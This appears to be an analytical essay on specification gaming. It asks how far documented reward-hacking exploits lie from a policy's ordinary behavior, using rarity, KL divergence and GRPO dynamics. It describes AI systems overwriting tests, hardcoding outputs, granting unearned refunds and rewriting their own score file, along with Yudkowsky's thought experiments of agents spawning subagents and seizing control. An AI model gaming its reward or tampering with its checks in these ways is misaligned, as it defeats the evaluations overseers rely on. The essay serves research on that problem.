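# How far documented specification-gaming exploits lie from a policy's ordinary behavior

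## The claim about extreme solutions and the catalogues of exploits

Specification gaming is behavior that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving what its designer intended. Many researchers call it reward hacking, and a particular way of doing it is called an exploit. In an early case from the spreadsheet *Specification Gaming Examples*, Peter Vamplew (2004) rewarded a Lego robot for staying on a track. Its only actions were turning left, turning right and going forward. The robot learned to reverse along a straight section by alternating left and right turns, instead of following the track forward around a curve. Was this behavior close to how the robot already moved, or was it an extreme that only a long search would find?

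Since 2018 researchers have gathered dozens of such cases into catalogues. The cases can look like evidence for a much larger claim, that the best-scoring solution to almost any objective is strange and extreme, and that training an AI on the objective will therefore produce it. An exploit one small change away from the policy's ordinary behavior supports that claim far less than a distant one does, and the catalogues seldom give enough detail to tell which kind a case is.

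### Policies, rewards and small updates

A policy, written π(a | s), is the rule a system uses to pick its actions. It gives a probability to each action a in each situation s. The policy of Vamplew's robot gave probabilities to three actions at each point on the track, while a chatbot's policy gives one to every possible next piece of text. In most current systems, a neural network computes these probabilities, and its adjustable numbers, called weights, determine the policy.

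The objective, or proxy reward, is the score that training pushes up. Designers rarely have a formula for what they want, so they pick something they can compute and hope it tracks what they want. The true reward is a measure of what they wanted. The robot's proxy reward was for staying on the track, when the goal was to move along it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, formalizes this gap with a definition from Skalse and colleagues, in which a reward function is hackable if optimizing it can decrease the true reward. Most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree in this sense. But the definition only requires that the decrease be possible, so it leaves open whether a particular training run will produce one.

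Reinforcement learning, the method behind most of the cases below, works by trial and score. The training program runs the current policy on a batch of tasks, scores each attempt, and changes the weights slightly so that the better-scoring attempts become more probable. Then it does the same again, hundreds or thousands of times. Write θ for the weights, τ for one whole attempt and R(τ) for its reward. The objective is the average reward, J(θ) = E[R(τ)], and in the simplest version each step is

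θ ← θ + α ∇J(θ), where ∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) ∇ log π_θ(τ)]

and α is a small number. Both averages run over attempts that the *current* policy makes. This matters a good deal for what follows. If a run collects 100,000 attempts, a behavior that the policy shows once in a thousand attempts will turn up about a hundred times and, if it scores well, grow more common. A behavior with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly not turn up at all, and its reward, however large, will do nothing to the weights. There is some slack in this, because all behaviors share the same weights and an update that favors one can make related ones more likely too. A remote behavior can come within reach that way, provided that a series of nearer ones leads toward it and each pays better than the last.

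Many catalogue entries come from artificial evolution, which uses no gradient but searches locally in a similar way. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual set-up. A researcher writes a fitness function, such as the distance a legged robot walks before it falls. The algorithm then breeds the controllers that walked farthest, with random changes, so that some of their offspring may walk farther still.

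### Edge instantiation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the risks of advanced AI, hypothesized that most utility functions (formal scores over outcomes) that people might write down or teach have their maximum at an edge of the solution space, and that this edge is a weird extreme from a human point of view. This is called edge instantiation.

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration comes from his reply to Bill Hibbard, who had suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile and training that goal on pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky argued that such an AI would instead fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. A quantity of matter M makes M/m faces of mass m, so once all the matter is used, the only way to get more faces is to reduce m. Because the objective doesn't constrain size, the faces end up as small as they can be while still counting as faces.

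The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the mechanism in general terms in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that when a system optimizes a function of n variables and the objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the solution. According to AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, he was worried about highly advanced AI and its ability to make high-quality decisions.

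"Often" is the right word. An unconstrained variable goes to an extreme only if moving it gains something on the variables that count, and only as far as the optimizer keeps pushing. A forum post, *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, tests the remark on an imaginary widget maker. Conventional production yields 10 widgets, efficient production 15, and dominating the world's widget industry 10,000. An AI with the goal of making as many as possible gains from the drastic option, while one with a target of 15 would seem to have no reason to do anything unusual. The post then shows why the modest target may not help. Let v be the number of widgets and −(v − 15)² the utility. The expected utility is

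−var(v) − (E[v] − 15)².

Sensible production is enough to satisfy the right-hand term. The variance term keeps improving as long as the AI can remove sources of randomness, and an abnormally low variance could mean excess capacity, control of the supply chain and nobody left who might interfere.

Yudkowsky's other example is similar. Someone tells an artificial agent to fill a cauldron, meaning about four buckets of water, and the agent floods the workplace because its utility increases with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron. If the owner then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it builds subagents, which build further agents that bring the water. If utility is instead 1 for at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, the agent can still raise its probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by making copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron in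 case something goes wrong. Yudkowsky concludes from failures like these that the problem is hard to fix with simple patches, but he does not call it unsolvable.

These are thought experiments about an agent that can compare an enormous range of plans and choose the one that scores highest. They bear on where the maximum of an objective lies, not on whether training reaches it. The maximum depends only on the score and the set of possible solutions, while the result of training also depends on the starting policy, how many attempts the run collects, and what happens to score well along the way. A run can settle on a mild exploit far below the top score because nothing near it scores better. It can also reach the top score with behavior that isn't very strange. Vamplew's robot may well have earned a perfect score for staying on the track just by wiggling backwards.

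Yudkowsky says edge instantiation is much less severe for non-advanced agents than for advanced ones, because advanced agents search larger spaces. An AI that has learned to value smiles might produce them by making people happy until it becomes able to make molecular ones. In his account, the agent itself ranks the options, at any stage of its thinking that sorts candidates and takes the highest, whereas the updates described above rank attempts from outside. So the mild exploits of a small robot don't refute edge instantiation, but they don't confirm it either. Yudkowsky warns that people who patch weak early forms of the problem may wrongly believe they have learned to handle it.

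Evidence that stronger search finds solutions farther from a policy's ordinary behavior would connect the hypothesis to training. In *Specification gaming*, an article from the AI company DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) propose that if the objective is even slightly wrong, a very good learning algorithm might find an intricate solution quite unlike the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would stay closer to the intended solution. This is plausible, but the article offers it as a reason for concern and includes no experiment that compares a strong and a weak algorithm on the same objective.

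### How researchers compiled the catalogues

Before 2018 most stories of this sort circulated by word of mouth. A researcher would find that a simulated creature had exploited a bug, fix the bug and tell the story at a conference, but publish on something else. To save such stories, Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to the mailing lists of digital evolution, the field that runs evolution inside computers. From 90 submissions they published 32 anecdotes, representing the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone behind a selected submission became a co-author, so the accounts are first-hand, which is a strength. But only part of the collection concerns specification gaming. Of its four groups of anecdotes, one covers evolution doing better than the experimenter expected, and another covers evolution converging on solutions found in nature.

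Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, posted a master list of 30 specification-gaming examples in April 2018. She merged existing lists by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others, put the entries in a common format, and opened a form for new ones. She included behaviors that were clearly hacks and left out those that were merely surprising or suboptimal. In a later retrospective, she counted 20 additions through the form and estimated that she had spent around ten hours on the list in total. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had around 60 examples. They traced the exploits to badly designed intermediate rewards, criteria missing from the objective, flawed reward models and simulator bugs. They acknowledged that they knew of no objective way to distinguish these exploits from welcome novel solutions such as AlphaGo's Move 37, which surprised human Go experts.

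*Specification Gaming Examples*, a later copy of the list, has 62 entries. A still later version has 69, the newest from 2023, and is titled *Goal Misgeneralisation*, although that term strictly names a different problem. According to the labels in that version, 29 entries come from reinforcement learning (five of them with a learned reward model), 26 from evolutionary or genetic methods, and seven from language models. The other seven include an image generator and a program that plays old Nintendo games.

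So the list doubled in two years and then nearly stopped growing. It is very unlikely that exploits ran out. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) points to many publicized cases since late 2024 involving reasoning models, language models that work through a problem at length before answering. The list ends in 2023, so it includes none of these. Newer compilations draw on different sources. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods that detect reward hacking, uses eleven public datasets, with categories such as hardcoding the expected outputs, modifying the tests and extracting the answer key. It also has a category for overwriting the code that computes the reward. In her retrospective, Krakovna knew of no real example of an agent taking control of its reward channel, and she guessed that agents at the time had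 too few actions available to them.

Adding the older catalogues together would count many cases twice. Of the 62 entries in *Specification Gaming Examples*, 14 came through Lehman and colleagues. The entries' sources also vary in quality. Most entries trace back to a paper or a laboratory's blog post, but the source for a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards, since its rear had no bumper sensors, is a tweet, and the source for an image classifier that read labels off hard-drive storage locations is a Hacker News comment.

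A few of the language-model entries seem not to be exploits at all. Two describe Microsoft's Bing chatbot insisting on a wrong date and threatening a user, and give "output the most likely next word" as the misspecified goal. Neither entry gives evidence that the false date or the threats scored well on that goal. Another entry describes a text generator that produced obscene text. The earlier version of the list explains that a programming error had flipped the sign of the reward, so training pushed directly toward negative sentiment. The later version omits this explanation and gives the goal as maximizing positive human feedback, so the policy appears to have found a loophole when it had simply optimized the reversed reward.

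### What the catalogues cannot show

Lehman and colleagues asked for surprises, which they define as outcomes that differ significantly from what the experimenter expected. Researchers therefore filtered for surprise when they decided which stories to send, and the organizers did so again when they chose among the submissions. Krakovna's list had a stricter criterion but got its examples in a similar way. She credits part of its success to the fun of reading about AI cheating in unexpected ways, and a comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a forum post of the list, reports a number of new submissions "as a result of the recent attention". A dull exploit, such as a policy padding its answers a little because the grader rewards length, makes a poor anecdote. The lists therefore probably lean toward cases that look bizarre, even if most exploits in practice are mundane.

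A subtler problem with surprise is that it measures how far a behavior lies from the *researcher's* expectations, while the question about Vamplew's robot is how far the behavior lies from what the *policy* was already doing. The first distance can be large even when the second is small. A designer who never thought of reversing will be startled by it, even in a robot that had been twitching left and right since its first minute.

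The catalogues show that training sometimes finds loopholes, but they also leave out the loopholes it never found. For every loophole listed, the same kind of training may have missed several others. In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained policies against AI judges with known loopholes that the policies exploited only when the researchers had first planted examples. The omission matters most for the claim about training, because if an objective has a grotesque maximum and training comes nowhere near it, there is no exploit to report.

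Measuring how often models exploit loopholes requires a different kind of study. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports on 21 text games with deliberately planted loopholes, where each model played five sequences of three games per environment. Exploitation rates varied widely, even among loopholes of the same type, because some were easier to discover than others. In a list of anecdotes, a bug found in nearly every run and a bug found in one run in a thousand would each get one entry.

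*Specification Gaming Examples* has columns for a description, a video, the authors, the original source and the person who submitted the case. The later version divides the description into intended goal, behavior and misspecified goal. Neither has a field for how many runs showed the exploit, when in training it appeared, or what the policy did just before. The descriptions sometimes include some of this information, as in the entry on simulated hide-and-seek, where hiders learned "in rare cases" to take a box and run with it endlessly.

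The entry for Vamplew's robot has no such phrase, and it does not say how many alternating turns the robot had to make before reversing earned extra reward. Without that number, we can't tell how far the exploit lay from the robot's ordinary behavior. If the robot began by choosing among its three actions at random, it would produce four alternating turns in a row about once in 40 tries (2/3⁴) and ten in a row about once in 30,000 (2/3¹⁰). If four turns were enough, then the exploit was part of the robot's ordinary behavior from the start. If it took ten, and shorter runs earned nothing extra, the robot would have needed a long search or a good deal of luck.

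Research on language models has begun to measure how often exploits occur, but not yet how they develop during training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who note that there is little systematic research on when specification gaming arises, built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something unintended. In one, a data-entry job lacks its task description, and a made-up answer passes the check. They tested four pairs of models, with one model in each pair from before reinforcement learning for reasoning and one from after. In every pair, the later model exploited the settings more often, with increases of 32% to 170% over the earlier model's rate. The earlier models were therefore already exploiting the settings at more than a third of the later rate, which a list of anecdotes would not have shown. Because they compared only the two ends of training, they leave to future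 work whether the rate rises smoothly or jumps at certain points in between.

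## Four ways to measure how far an exploit is from ordinary behavior

An exploit can be far from a policy's ordinary behavior in several senses. It may be only one word away from an ordinary output and still almost never occur, or it may already occur fairly often and would be ruinous if it occurred every time. Four measures distinguish these senses. Three compare the exploit with the starting policy (the policy before the training run in question), and the fourth compares the exploit's score with the highest possible score.

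The starting probability is how often the starting policy already produces the exploit. The path is the series of intermediate behaviors that lead to the exploit, and whether each scores higher than the last. The behavioral difference is how much the exploit's actions and their results differ from those of ordinary behavior. Closeness to the maximum is how near the exploit's score is to the highest the objective allows. Edge instantiation predicts that, for most objectives, the highest-scoring behavior will be very different from ordinary behavior.

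### An invented example

Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer support tickets. It trains the model with an automatic grader that gives each reply up to 10 points, mostly for how pleased the customer seems. Ordinary replies average 5. Three exploits are open to the model:

1. Because of a bug, any reply that begins with the word "Resolved" gets 10 points. The starting policy begins this way once in 100,000 replies.
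2. Customers like refunds, so a reply that grants one gets 8 points even if the customer had no claim to it. The starting policy already grants a refund in one reply out of five.
3. The model can reach the file that stores its scores. To give itself a 10 it must find the file, open it and write in it. The starting policy takes each step with probability 1 in 1,000, given the one before. An attempt that stops partway scores below 5, since the customer is still waiting.

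| Exploit | Starting probability | Path | Behavioral difference | Closeness to the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening with "Resolved" | 1 in 100,000 | a single step | one word | 10 out of 10 |
| Refunding everyone | 1 in 5 | every extra refund raises the average | small in one reply, ruinous over a year | 8 out of 10 |
| Rewriting the score file | 1 in a billion | the score drops before it jumps | large | 10 out of 10 |

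Adding "Resolved" is rare and gets a perfect score, but the rest of the reply stays as helpful as before. Refunding everyone is by far the most common exploit at the start and scores lowest, but it would bankrupt the shop. Of the three, only rewriting the score file looks like the distant extreme that edge instantiation describes, and it scores no higher than adding "Resolved".

Something like the "Resolved" case happens with honest solutions. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) examines language models whose reinforcement learning had made some valid ways of solving arithmetic problems rare. Probability dropped most at the opening number, which determines the kind of solution that follows. Pasting a minimal opening into the model's own failed attempts produced a valid solution 17.6% of the time, so the model could still carry out these solutions but rarely started them.

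### Starting probability and rarity

If the starting policy π₀ produces an exploit with probability p, the exploit's rarity is ln(1/p), measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Refunds have a rarity of 1.6 nats, "Resolved" 11.5 and the score file 20.7. Logarithms are convenient because they let us add the rarities of steps in a sequence instead of multiplying their probabilities. Each one-in-a-thousand step toward the score file adds 6.9 nats.

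The value of p depends on what counts as the same exploit. When Vamplew's robot chooses at random among three actions, any exact sequence of 100 turns has a rarity of 100 ln 3 ≈ 110 nats, whether or not it is an exploit. So p has to be the total probability of all versions of the exploit. It also depends on the prompts and the sampling settings.

The probability p that a language model produces a given exploit is almost never exactly zero. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the model's final layer gives some probability to every finite text that the generation rules permit. In n independent samples, the chance of seeing the exploit at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so an exploit with p far below 1/n will usually not appear. If n samples contain no exploit, p could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

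Smaller values of p are hard to estimate. Researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, gave a language model coding problems with flawed graders and hints about the flaws. Near the start of training, the model exploited a flaw twice in about 10,000 attempts. The researchers then tried to estimate the rate with importance sampling. They began the model's reasoning with text likely to lead to an exploit, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. The early estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. The text they supplied contained open reasoning about cheating, whereas 38 of 60 early exploits came from reasoning without words such as "cheat" or "bypass". The model mostly exploited the flaws by accident while trying to do something benign. People who estimate p by imagining how a deliberate cheater would proceed may therefore judge an exploit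 to be much farther from ordinary behavior than it is. The hints presumably raised the rate, so two in 10,000 is a poor guide to the rate on problems without hints.

### The cost of making an exploit common

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a trained policy π it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)],

with the sum over all possible outputs y. If training raises the exploit's share of outputs from p to q, the policy must move by at least

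q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] nats.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) derives this expression for pass/fail rewards, but it holds for any set of outputs. Multiplying the probability of every version of the exploit by q/p, and of every other output by (1 − q)/(1 − p), changes the exploit's total probability from p to q with the smallest possible KL divergence. Any other way of reaching q also changes the relative probabilities of outputs within those two groups, which increases the divergence. As q approaches 1, the minimum approaches ln(1/p), so an exploit's rarity is also the smallest KL divergence needed to make the policy produce it every time.

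KL divergence takes no account of consequences. Refunding everyone has a divergence of only 1.6 nats, while opening every reply with "Resolved" has one of 11.5. It also isn't symmetric, as best-of-n search shows. Best-of-n draws n outputs from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this moves the policy by at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, an expression that many papers had given as the exact value. If a policy has two equally likely outputs, best-of-n can never move it by more than ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, even though the bound keeps growing with n. For n = 256 the bound is 4.5 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − ln n with the two policies swapped inside the divergence, or about 249 nats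 for the same n. The swapped divergence is large when the new policy rarely produces outputs that were common under the starting policy.

Many training runs subtract a penalty of b times the KL divergence from the reward r. The best possible policy then has a simple form:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/b).

Each output's old probability is multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward, so two equally rewarded answers keep their old odds relative to each other, whether or not they are honest. Suppose the starting policy solves a problem honestly 10% of the time and exploits the grader 0.09% of the time, and both pass. Even with a near-zero penalty, the exploit ends up at 0.0009/0.1009, or about 0.9% of answers. A reward advantage of Δr multiplies the odds by exp(Δr/b), where b is the strength of the penalty. With b = 0.1, an exploit that scored 0.73 more than the honest answer would have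 its odds multiplied by about 1,500, which would raise it to roughly 93% of answers.

Without a penalty, there may be no single best policy. Dymetman notes that under a pass/fail reward, infinitely many policies tie for the maximum, from one that repeats a single passing answer to one that keeps the full variety of the starting policy's passing answers. This matters for edge instantiation because a strange policy and a quite ordinary one can both reach the maximum. The formula also describes an optimum that real training may not reach, and experiments have found departures from it in both directions.

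### A worked example

In one experiment, a small language model learned to overwrite the tests that graded its code. This exploit had a starting probability of 0.09%, and the run drew 256 samples per step.

The first step contains 256 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.23 exploits on average. The chance that it contains at least one is about 21%, and the chance of still having seen none after 20 such steps is about 1%. The rarity is ln(1/0.0009) ≈ 7.0 nats. Reaching a share of 93% costs at least

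0.93 ln(0.93/0.0009) + 0.07 ln(0.07/0.9991) ≈ 6.45 − 0.19 ≈ 6.3 nats.

Starting probabilities vary from prompt to prompt, which usually makes the true average KL divergence higher. For comparison, best-of-n would need about 2,950 samples per answer to produce this exploit 93% of the time, assuming nothing else scores as well. At that n, the upper bound on the KL divergence is 7.0 nats, and the exact value under a pass/fail reward is 6.3 nats.

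So an exploit that a tester could easily miss in several hundred samples will very probably turn up within the first 20 steps of training. The score file in the shop example is three times as rare, measured in nats, and at 256 samples per step it would take about four million steps to turn up once. The expected wait grows exponentially with rarity in nats, so a difference of a few nats matters.

### How training finds or misses a rare exploit

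GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a common way of training language models by reinforcement. For each prompt it samples a group of answers and gives answer i the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (their standard deviation).

The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose one answer out of 16 passes by an exploit and the rest fail. The exploit gets an advantage of 3.9, and each failure gets −0.26. If eight honest answers also pass, the exploit and each honest answer get only 0.88. If all 16 pass, every answer gets zero. An exploit therefore gains most on prompts that the policy can't yet solve honestly.

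When every answer in the group fails, the advantages are also zero, so the only gradient comes from any KL penalty, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. An exploit that never appears in a group therefore gets no direct reinforcement, and one that rarely appears gets little. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relates how much a policy can learn from a prompt to the variance of the reward. If only the exploit passes, that variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.0009 in the worked example and 0.25 once half the answers are exploits. Training therefore starts slowly and speeds up as each exploit makes the next more likely. If the grader accepts the exploit only some of the time, the relevant quantity is p times the chance of acceptance, which Lyu and colleagues call exposure.

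A rare exploit can also lose ground while it waits. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate the chance that a group produces an update but contains no example of some rare type of rewarded answer. With overall pass rate μ, rare type's probability t and group size N, it is

(1 − t)ᴺ − (μ − t)ᴺ − (1 − μ)ᴺ.

For μ = 0.5 and t = 0.01, this gives 49% for groups of 2, 92% for groups of 8 and 8% for groups of 256. Small groups often produce no update, and very large ones usually include the rare type. At intermediate sizes, most updates reinforce the common successes, and since probabilities must sum to one, the rare type can shrink even as the total share of passing answers grows. Plyusov and colleagues were concerned with losing unusual correct solutions, but the same calculation applies to a rare exploit competing with common honest answers, where shrinking the rare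 type is welcome.

None of this accounts for the weights that different answers share. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes how shared weights affect a wrong answer that a flawed grader accepts on some prompts. When the gradients for different prompts point in similar directions, training on a prompt where the grader accepts the answer makes it more likely on every prompt, and training on a prompt where the grader rejects it makes it less likely. The size of each change depends on how often the policy gives the answer on the prompt being trained. A policy can thus become more likely to use an exploit on a prompt where it has never tried it, if the exploit was rewarded on other prompts. If each prompt had its own weights, training on one would have no effect on the others.

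Rewarding correct answers can also make exploits more common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) splits the growth in exploits' share of accepted answers into two parts, hack bias and leakage. Hack bias comes from the reward that exploits earn, and is proportional to their current share if everything else stays fixed. Leakage arises when the change in weights that favors correct answers over rejected ones favors exploits even more. While exploits are very rare, hack bias is usually small, so leakage largely determines whether their share rises or falls. Leakage can also be negative, in which case learning the task makes the exploit rarer.

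*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared how far reinforcement learning and supervised training move a model from its starting policy. Both methods adjust log π(y), but reinforcement learning samples the answers y from the current policy, while supervised training imitates answers from a fixed outside dataset. On a small image task where many different labelings counted as correct, reinforcement learning reached high accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence than supervised training on arbitrary correct labels, even without a KL penalty. It didn't find the closest solution, since supervised training on labels chosen to minimize KL divergence preserved the model's old skills even better. A tendency toward nearby solutions offers no particular protection against exploits, because it favors an exploit over real competence when the exploit is closer and both earn full marks.

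Wu and colleagues tested reach more directly, using honest solutions to math, logic and coding questions. They made six comparisons between base and trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, giving both models a thousand or more attempts per question. At most 2% of the questions the trained model solved were ones the base model never solved. On hard graph-coloring problems, training raised success on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but the base model could also solve all of them in 2,048 attempts. These results suggest that training mostly raises the probability of solutions the base model could already produce. However, the share was 10% for a smaller model in the same study, so training isn't strictly limited to such solutions. Training may also find new exploits more or less easily than new correct solutions.

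### Paths that rise and paths that first lose score

Training may still reach an exploit that is too rare to sample if the behaviors leading to it are rewarded. In the score-file example, suppose a quirk in the grader gives 6 points for finding the file, 7 for opening it and 10 for writing in it. The policy finds the file once in a thousand replies, which is often enough for training to reinforce it. Each later step also turns up about once in a thousand replies once the step before it has become common. Discovering the three steps takes a few thousand samples, plus the training needed to make each one common. Without the intermediate rewards, discovering the exploit would take a billion samples, although its starting probability is the same in both cases.

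With the original scoring, an unfinished attempt gets 4 or less and an ordinary reply gets 5. The policy still finds the file once in a thousand replies, but it almost always stops there and scores lower than usual, so finding the file becomes rarer as training continues. If the probability of that step falls to one in 10,000, the probability of the whole exploit falls to one in 10 billion.

Refunds have the easiest path. A policy that grants refunds in a share x of its replies averages 5 + 3x points, so every increase in x raises the average, and no single update has to discover anything. "Resolved" has no intermediate steps, so the score neither rises gradually nor drops on the way to it. At 256 samples per step, it would take about 390 steps on average to appear once, and its 10 points would then stand out against a group averaging 5.

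Researchers can seldom list every path to an exploit, and an update can shift related behaviors that nobody thought to list. Finding that one path lowers the score doesn't show that every path does.

### Gradient steps, mutations and a search over all plans

A policy-gradient step favors answers that are already common. Li and colleagues consider two equally rewarded answers in a policy with separate weights for each prompt. In their formula, exact gradient training changes the odds between the two at a rate proportional to the difference in their probabilities times the share of answers that still fail. The odds shift toward the more common answer and stop changing only when every answer passes or the two are equally likely. Under the penalty formula, by contrast, the odds never change.

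In an evolutionary algorithm, the distance between two behaviors depends instead on how many changes to the controller separate them and whether the versions in between survive selection. A mutation changes the controller itself, for instance one number in the network that drives a simulated creature's legs, and the algorithm then scores a whole run of the altered creature. Because that one number may affect every movement, behavior that the parent would never have shown can appear in a single generation. An algorithm that keeps its best individuals also needs to find an exploit only once. If the exploiter's descendants double each generation, they fill a population of 1,000 in about ten generations. A mutation that leaves the score unchanged can also survive by luck, so a population can drift across a region where scores are equal and a policy gradient would be zero.

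If the agent in Yudkowsky's thought experiments could compare every possible plan, an exploit's starting probability and the path to it wouldn't matter. Training can't practically work this way, because even Vamplew's robot has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible sequences of 100 turns. Best-of-n compares only finished outputs, so lower scores along the path don't stop it from reaching an exploit, but it still needs about 1/p samples to find one with probability p.

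### Reward hacking relative to a reference policy

Behavioral difference is the hardest of the four measures to quantify. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) make the most useful attempt in *Correlated Proxies*, where they define reward hacking by comparison with a reference policy they call the base policy. They argue that designers have some typical behavior in mind when they write a reward. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward (r > 0) over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

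Under this definition, optimizing a reward with its sign flipped isn't hacking, because that reward was never a reasonable proxy. The definition also sets a threshold, since a mediocre policy that still beats the base policy hasn't hacked anything. But it leaves out mild exploits. A model that solves more problems than before and also fakes a few test results may well earn more true reward, yet most people would say that it games its specification.

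In one simulation, a few self-driving cars share a highway with cars that behave like human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is short commutes. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speeds come with shorter commutes. But the cars trained on speed blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic flowing freely and left the cars on the ramps stuck. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the exploit occurred in situations where nobody had reason to check the proxy.

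Whether one compares actions or results matters in another simulation, where a policy gives insulin to diabetes patients and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A trained policy can give only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each decision, so its actions look very similar, but the small differences accumulate and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy reaches each situation and acts in a given way there. Penalizing differences in actions did no better than the base policy on true reward (about −73,000 for both), while penalizing differences in occupancy raised it to about −48,000. In the traffic simulation, the gap between the two penalties was much smaller, and both easily beat the base policy.

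They also replace KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average of π/π₀ − 1 over what the trained policy does. This grows much faster for rare behavior. Raising an exploit from 9% to 93% costs 2.0 nats of KL divergence and a χ² of 8.6. If the exploit starts at 0.09% instead, the KL cost roughly triples to 6.3, and χ² rises to 960. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in units of standard deviations under the base policy,

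true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

With r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of more than 0.6 standard deviations guarantees that the true reward has not fallen below the base policy's. For an exploit that began very rare, χ² becomes so large that the guarantee is useless. How well the proxy tracks the true reward near the base policy is then no longer evidence about the exploit, though the theorem doesn't imply that the exploit must do harm.

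A large difference in results can still come from a few decisions. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) correct a reward using judgments of whether a run of the proxy-trained policy or a run of a reference policy is better. They designed the method for human judges, though a statistical model supplied the judgments in their experiments. They argue that correcting the reward for only a few transitions between situations may be enough to restore good behavior. Their method is meant for the common case where no high-performing reference policy exists. The base policy in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition represents the behavior a designer had in mind, while the starting policy is whatever the run began with. In much of the older work, that was a network with random weights, whose ordinary behavior was mostly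 twitching.

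## The boat race, the Lego arm and other hand-written rewards

The policy steering the boat in OpenAI's CoastRunners experiment almost certainly began as a network of that kind. In CoastRunners, people try to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the company had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the boat found an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored higher than is possible by completing the course in the normal way, and on average 20% higher than human players.

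No human racer drives like this, so the behavior is very far from a person's racing, but it may be close to that of an untrained network. An untrained boat wanders about and now and then hits a target. Attempts with a hit score higher, so training makes the steering that led to them more common. Once the boat regularly hits one target in the lagoon, it scores more if it happens to turn toward the second than if it drives past, and more again if it keeps turning toward the third. If the first target has reappeared by then, turning a little further in the same direction gives a fourth hit. Each extra bit of turning can therefore raise the score before the boat has ever completed a lap. The timing can come last, as a small correction to a loop that already scores points.

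This is a reconstruction, because OpenAI published no training curve and didn't describe the boat's early behavior. The boat may have raced more or less normally for a long time before it settled into circling in the lagoon. OpenAI also didn't report how many runs ended that way.

It is also unclear whether circling earned the highest possible score. Krakovna and colleagues write that the reward for targets changed the optimal policy to going in circles, which is more than OpenAI showed. OpenAI compared the boat with human players and with a normal run of the course, not with other loops. A tighter circle or a richer group of targets might have scored more, and a 20% lead over human players is little evidence that the boat's score was the maximum.

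OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations as one remedy, since nearly everyone would try to finish the course. A policy that started out racing like a person would circle the lagoon much less often than one that started out wandering. Even so, the exploit might not be hard to reach from there. A racing boat could add one lap of the lagoon if there were time, collect three more targets and carry on with the race.

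### The bicycle, and a rule against paying for loops

A simulated bicycle had already learned a similar loop in the 1990s. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained it to balance and then to ride to a goal. Their first experiments rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point. A later retelling, *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, calls these "tiny circles", which makes the exploit sound more contrived than it was. A beginner that can stay upright but can't yet steer well will probably ride in wide curves anyway, and about half of any closed loop leads toward the goal.

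The circles were probably not the best way to exploit this reward, either. If the reward was proportional to the ground gained toward a distant goal, a lap of radius r gains 2r over a ride of 2πr, so it earns 1/π, or about 32%, of the reward for riding the same distance straight toward the goal. A long, narrow loop toward the goal and back would have earned nearly 50%. Riding straight earns the most per meter, but the reward stops when the bicycle arrives.

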